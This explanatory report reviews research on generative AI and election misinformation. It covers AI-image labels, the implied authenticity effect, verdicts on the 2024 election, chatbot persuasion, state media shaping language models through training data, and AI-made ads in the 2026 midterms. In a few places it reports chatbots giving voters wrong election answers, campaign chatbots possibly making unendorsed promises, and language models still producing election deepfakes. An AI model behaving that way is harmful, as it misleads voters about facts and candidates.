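In 2023, Tucker argued that a label on an AI image could tell people how it was made without judging whether it was true. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) tested whether people understand labels that way. In an online experiment with political images, a label made participants think humans had played a smaller part in creating the image, but it did not change how true they thought the image was or whether they said they would engage with it.

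This supports Tucker's distinction, since people took the label as information only about where an image came from. A voter who believes a false image may therefore go on believing what it shows after learning that AI made it. The label worked equally well on images that AI had not made, so a platform that mislabels a real photograph will mislead people about its origin.

Other researchers have found that labels do affect belief. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made the AI images seem less authentic, but they reduced people's belief in the posts and willingness to share them even when the claims were true. A labelled AI picture could therefore make readers doubt an accurate news story about a housing bill.

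Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, also found an effect on belief. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts in random order. Six contained real news photographs and six contained images that AI had generated or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants then rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

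Either label lowered the rating of an AI image by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations, which is a small to medium effect. The two labels worked equally well, although only one warned that the post might mislead. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful and don't think much about its wording. An earlier American experiment found an effect about half as large for the label "AI-generated".

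The studies found different effects of labels on belief, perhaps partly because they used different kinds of images. The German participants judged whether an event had happened, and the picture was often their main evidence, so learning that AI made it was a good reason to doubt the event. The larger study found that people also doubted news stories that merely had an AI illustration, which is a poor reason to doubt a story. Sanderson and Tucker's finding that labels did not change belief is the exception so far, and it would be risky to assume that it holds for labels in general.

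### What labels do to everything else

No platform can label every AI image, and people who see labels on some pictures may conclude that the rest are real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It matters most for deliberate deception, because if someone removes the label from a fake, the labels on other pictures would make it more believable.

In their second experiment, Sanderson and colleagues showed people labelled AI images and then unlabelled ones, also made by AI. Overall, seeing the labels hardly changed whether people thought humans had made the later images. The researchers attribute this to two reactions that nearly cancelled each other out. After seeing the labels, people were more inclined to think an image without one was real, but they were also more aware that AI images were around and so more sceptical of all images.

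The total effect is easier to trust than the explanation for it, because researchers can randomly assign who sees labels but not who becomes sceptical. Splitting an effect into two paths therefore usually requires extra assumptions. If the explanation is right, the two effects may not keep offsetting each other, since people who get used to labels could lose their scepticism but keep trusting unlabelled content.

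The larger American study did find that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues found the same, with a rise of 1.9 points on the 100-point scale (95% interval 0.6 to 3.1). But the rise was 2.4 points for real photographs and only 1.1 for unlabelled AI images, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of the effect may therefore have been greater trust in real news pictures, which is a benefit. The sample was too small to settle this. It was also skilled with the internet and young, with only 4 of the 877 participants aged 65 or older.

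These estimates allow a rough calculation of how many fakes a platform must label to do more good than harm. Suppose it labels a share *c* of all false AI images. Each label lowers belief in that image by 9.1 points, and the presence of labels raises belief in each of the others by 1.9. The average change in belief is then:

change = −9.1*c* + 1.9(1 − *c*)

Average belief does not change when *c* is about 17%. Labelling half of the false images lowers it by 3.6 points, while labelling 5% raises it by about 1.4. With the smaller estimate for AI images, 1.1 points, the threshold falls to about 11%. The calculation assumes that the effect on unlabelled images stays the same whatever share of images is labelled, which nobody has shown.

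Even so, a threshold this low is fairly encouraging for the use of labels, unless people trying to deceive others remove them. The 2023 proposal to mark images at the source had the same weakness.

### Looking a story up

In an earlier study of Google search, the center's researchers found that people who searched for information about a false news article became more likely to believe it. Teachers and fact-checkers often recommend such searches to people who doubt a story. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. A new false story may have little reliable coverage, so a search can turn up other unreliable sites that repeat it.

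On its *In Progress Research* page, the center lists a follow-up experiment in which people use ChatGPT instead of Google to evaluate news. A chatbot could do better because it gives one answer instead of a page of links and might identify a claim as false. It could also repeat the claim in more confident language than any of the sites it came from. In a related project, the center is studying how propaganda from authoritarian governments gets into the text used to train language models, which could affect a chatbot's answers when people ask it to check a story.

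## Did the 2024 election prove them right?

Six weeks after the vote, CSMaP's leaders thought the election had "more or less" matched what the center argued in January, that fears about generative AI were "largely overblown" but that it could further erode trust. In *2024 Year in Review*, Sanderson, Nagler and Tucker (2024) wrote that generative AI "didn't disrupt the election as many feared", though its rise may have added to a broader mistrust of information.

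Their summary is firmer than the January article, in which they wrote that people who expected a flood of AI misinformation and people who expected little effect might both be right. They also described several ways AI could break the pattern found in older studies. That article is consistent with an election without a disaster, but also with one in which a fake spread widely on TikTok. The result therefore confirms less than the summary suggests.

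Sanderson, Nagler and Tucker also reported that many large platforms had restricted or ended researchers' access to data, and that the growth of video and audio had made online politics harder to track. They therefore knew less about what voters saw in 2024 than the center had known about Twitter users in 2016.

### The evidence on mistrust

The review supports the claim about mistrust with a comment Tucker made to the news agency AFP. Tucker said that as people get used to AI being everywhere, they can more easily persuade themselves that unwelcome things are not true, and politicians can take advantage of this. In October 2026, Tucker gave the fact-checking site Snopes an example from the 2024 campaign, quoted on CSMaP's *In the Media* page: Trump disliked the size of some crowds and "just called it deepfakes".

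Trump tried to benefit from the liar's dividend, but the example doesn't show how many people believed him, or how many of them would have dismissed the pictures anyway. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, claims like his did not reduce trust in the media. Trust in institutions was also falling before ChatGPT existed, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was to blame. Showing that would require comparing people who had heard a lot about deepfakes with similar people who had heard little, and the review describes no such study.

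### Two more sceptical verdicts

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, went further than CSMaP. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they argued that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation. They examined all 78 cases that Wired had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and judged whether the people behind each one meant to deceive. In 39 cases they found no such intent. For example, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of their own voice to talk to voters. The 39 also included chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, which could cause harm even though nobody intended the errors.

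For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the US election.

The cost estimates are good evidence that the famous fakes of 2024 did not require AI, but they are weaker evidence against Tucker's 2023 argument, which was about volume. At $300 each, ten fakes made without AI cost $3,000 and 10,000 cost $3 million. With AI, the extra 9,990 cost very little. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that more fakes compete for the same attention and mostly reach partisans who already agree with them. They add that this may apply best to close races in polarized countries, where both sides already reach voters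 well.

The one-half figure applies only to Wired's list, and AI use in general may differ. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the list might be short either because deepfakes were rare or because the list missed many of them. They also corrected their first version, which had said that most uses were not deceptive.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reached a similar conclusion from research on persuasion. Both had been sceptical since their 2023 commentary with Mercier. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads affected turnout only slightly, much less than commentators often assume. If well-funded campaigns with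 direct access to voters have so little effect, an anonymous fake on social media is unlikely to have more.

Simon and Altay repeat their earlier argument that attention and demand limit misinformation. They add that AI would make public information worse overall only if it helped liars more than honest people. They allow that AI content could have more influence on subjects where little else is available, which might include some local races. The average of zero comes from general elections, where most voters can rely on party labels, and it may not hold in primaries, where the candidates share a party.

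### What the missing data leave open

In March 2025 Brennen and colleagues argued that there was too little data to support either the alarm or its dismissal. They had found only 71 examples in their own search. They called it "impetuous" to declare that political misinformation "is not an AI problem", a phrase from the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay.

That objection also applies to CSMaP's own conclusion, because the same data were missing in December, when Sanderson, Nagler and Tucker wrote that AI had not disrupted the election.

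The gap matters more for some effects than for others. Journalists, fact-checkers and rival campaigns were looking for a fake that could swing the presidential race, and they would probably have noticed one that reached tens of millions of voters. Nobody reported one, which is fairly good evidence that none existed. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a voice clone that circulated in one county, or thousands of messages that campaigns wrote with chatbots and never disclosed. The center's doubts about the effects of such uses still rest on studies of misinformation from before ChatGPT. Those studies are a reasonable basis for expecting small effects, but the 2024 election did not test that expectation.

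In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agreed that generative AI had caused no catastrophe in 2024 but warned against mistaking this for stability.

### The criticism of misinformation research

Sanderson and Brennen sounded more certain in Noema's *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (August 2025), where they wrote that the AI content of the 2024 presidential race "hardly rises to the level" of the threat many experts had predicted. Most of it was cartoons and propaganda for people who already agreed, such as a picture of Trump in a prison jumpsuit. They presented no new data on who had seen it. They mainly argued that researchers, including themselves, had spent a decade treating misinformation as a problem of false claims that persuade people, and that the fear of AI repeated this mistake.

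Critics of the definition of misinformation argue that researchers often cannot tell which claims are true while events are still unfolding. Platforms for months moderated the theory that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory as misinformation, but intelligence officials now consider it credible.

The prevalence criticism is that alarming totals look small beside everything else people see. Russia's Internet Research Agency published about 80,000 posts on Facebook between 2015 and 2017 that reached an estimated 126 million users. In roughly the same period, Americans saw more than 11 trillion posts from Facebook pages. The first figure counts posts published and the last counts views, but the Russian share would still be small if both were counted in views. If each of the 126 million users had seen 100 Russian posts, a number invented here for illustration, the total would be 12.6 billion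 views, or about 0.1% of 11 trillion.

Critics argue that misinformation seems to change few minds. The people who see most of it are committed partisans, so they may read it mostly because of beliefs they already held.

The first criticism weakens the second. If researchers can't reliably identify misinformation, they can't be sure that it makes up 0.15% of what Americans watch and read. Sanderson and Brennen partly acknowledge this, noting that broader definitions, or a focus on a single platform, raise the share to roughly 5% to 10%, and that problems of definition make these figures hard to interpret.

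Research from within the center casts doubt on the causal criticism that online content rarely changes behavior. Jennifer Allen, a member of its faculty, estimated with colleagues that 5 million more Americans would have been vaccinated against Covid-19 if they had not seen vaccine-sceptical content on Facebook. According to the Guardian's account, listed by CSMaP, this would have saved about 21,000 lives. A decision about a new vaccine is probably easier to influence than a vote for president, because few people have a lifelong loyalty to either side of a vaccine debate. Vaccine-sceptical content also doesn't have to be false, so the estimate supports Sanderson and Brennen's view that truth is the wrong thing to focus on.

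Sanderson and Brennen's own example is the false story Trump spread in 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating cats and dogs. Reporters quickly disproved it. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, replied that he was willing to "create stories" to get the media's attention. Sanderson and Brennen conclude that the story was meant to make people talk about immigration, so correcting it did little to stop that. An AI picture that fools nobody could serve the same purpose, and studies that measure whether people believe a claim would miss the effect.

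Sanderson and Brennen would put more effort into giving people information they need. In a 2023 project, researchers and a Spanish-language fact-checking site used a WhatsApp group to answer questions from Hispanic communities in South Florida, including how to get a mammogram with too little insurance. They also favor "middleware", software from outside companies that lets people choose how a platform selects and orders the posts they see. They want more research on how information, true or false, shapes people's identities and communities. They report no measured results for these ideas, although they criticize the earlier fight against misinformation for achieving little in a decade.

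### Chatbots that argue

The research behind CSMaP's doubts mostly concerns posts and articles, which, unlike chatbots, can't answer a reader's objections. Simon and Altay accepted in 2025 that conversations with language models could change opinions on many topics and reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but thought the models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages.

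Simon and Altay also cite early evidence that the models persuade people by giving them facts and answering their objections. In one experiment, a model greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra program. A model may therefore argue better for a well-supported claim than for a false one. But Simon and Altay acknowledge that it can also pick facts selectively to support a dubious position.

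One conversation with a chatbot might persuade people more than the political ads that Simon and Altay reviewed, although opinions on a single topic are probably easier to change than a choice between two parties. But a campaign would have difficulty getting voters to talk to the chatbot. Simon and Altay note that participants in the experiments were paid to do so, and that conventional campaign methods were still easier to use on a large scale.

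Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation moved a person's opinion by 20 points, that the effect lasted, and that 5% of voters had such a conversation. Average opinion among all voters would move by 1 point (0.05 × 20). A chatbot that every voter already used could produce the same average shift by moving each of them 1 point, and the company running it would not need to recruit anyone.

Governments may be able to influence chatbots they don't run. In May 2026 Nature published a study by Hannah Waight, Tucker and others on how state-controlled media affect language models through training data. They found that chatbots gave answers more favorable to governments when asked in the languages of countries with tighter control of the media. This kind of influence avoids the problem of reaching an audience, because people ask for the answers themselves. But the study didn't measure whether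 the answers changed readers' beliefs.

People do not yet seem to ask chatbots for much political advice. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes data that Nagler presented at a CSMaP conference just before the 2026 midterms. In collections of queries to ChatGPT and Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI, between 5% and 18% of the queries were political. Most of these were requests for facts, such as the date of an election, and far fewer were requests for judgments, such as whom to vote for. In a Pew survey, only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

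The 8% probably understates contact with AI. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports an AAPC Foundation survey in which about two in five voters had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Those who saw a summary may simply have searched for a polling place and read the first thing on the page. For them, accuracy is a bigger concern than persuasion. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbot answers about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote were mostly accurate, at about 92% to 95%. They were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

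Campaigns have also begun initiating the conversations. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative said in April 2026 that AI agents that would phone voters to persuade them were "on the horizon". By the week of the midterms, Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, expected the use of chatbots to grow and warned that they might make promises the campaign did not endorse. If voters stay on the line, real campaigns will become more like the experiments.

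### The 2026 midterms

AI became a normal part of American campaign advertising within two years of the 2024 election. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with spending of about $20 million. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) raised the count to at least 164 ads and just under $80 million in early September. In October the count reached 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

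The exact multiple is unreliable because researchers find these ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own observation. The project calls its 2026 figures an undercount, and the 2024 figure may be even less complete. But even if the true 2024 total was $5 million, 100 times the recorded figure, spending still grew about 37-fold.

Some of the ads were deepfakes of opponents. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America". In another, from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, read aloud posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters, according to The American Prospect (2026). The Talarico ad shows that a video's provenance is a separate question from its veracity, because the fake video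 quoted real posts.

In September, 69% of the ads the project had found, accounting for 78% of the spending, carried no AI disclaimer. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos lacked one in October. CTP's experiment had suggested that honest disclosure reduces support for a candidate, and no federal law required disclosure.

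Paid advertising weakens one of the arguments from January 2024, which was that most people never saw fake news sites. A campaign can buy time on broadcast television and put a deepfake in front of undecided voters. There is still evidence that political ads of any kind rarely change votes in a general election. The spending figures do not show whether AI ads work better than other ads, and campaigns may have chosen them because they are cheap to make.

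Other cases in 2026 test the older research. The New York Times found at least 304 AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker thought AI videos might spread beyond partisan networks on TikTok, but the number of accounts does not show how many people watched. OpenAI stopped an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said legitimate outlets had published some of this material. A study that classifies stories by their publisher would count those stories as credible news.

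CSMaP's researchers expressed differing views. In October, Nagler told the technology site CNET that bad actors could use AI to speed up their campaigns and translate them, and that "we would be foolish not to worry". In November, Tucker told AFP that people were clearly using deepfakes to spread misinformation, some of it politically relevant, but also in creative ways that were not meant to deceive. Tucker said a video of a politician flying in a cape, for example, is a bid for attention.

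Tucker seemed more concerned about chatbots. Social media "mostly happened in public", as Newsweek paraphrased Tucker in September, but nearly all chatbot conversations are private, which leaves researchers with "an enormous blind spot". People had donated the ChatGPT conversations in Nagler's data, and someone who asked a chatbot how to vote might not have wanted to share the answer.
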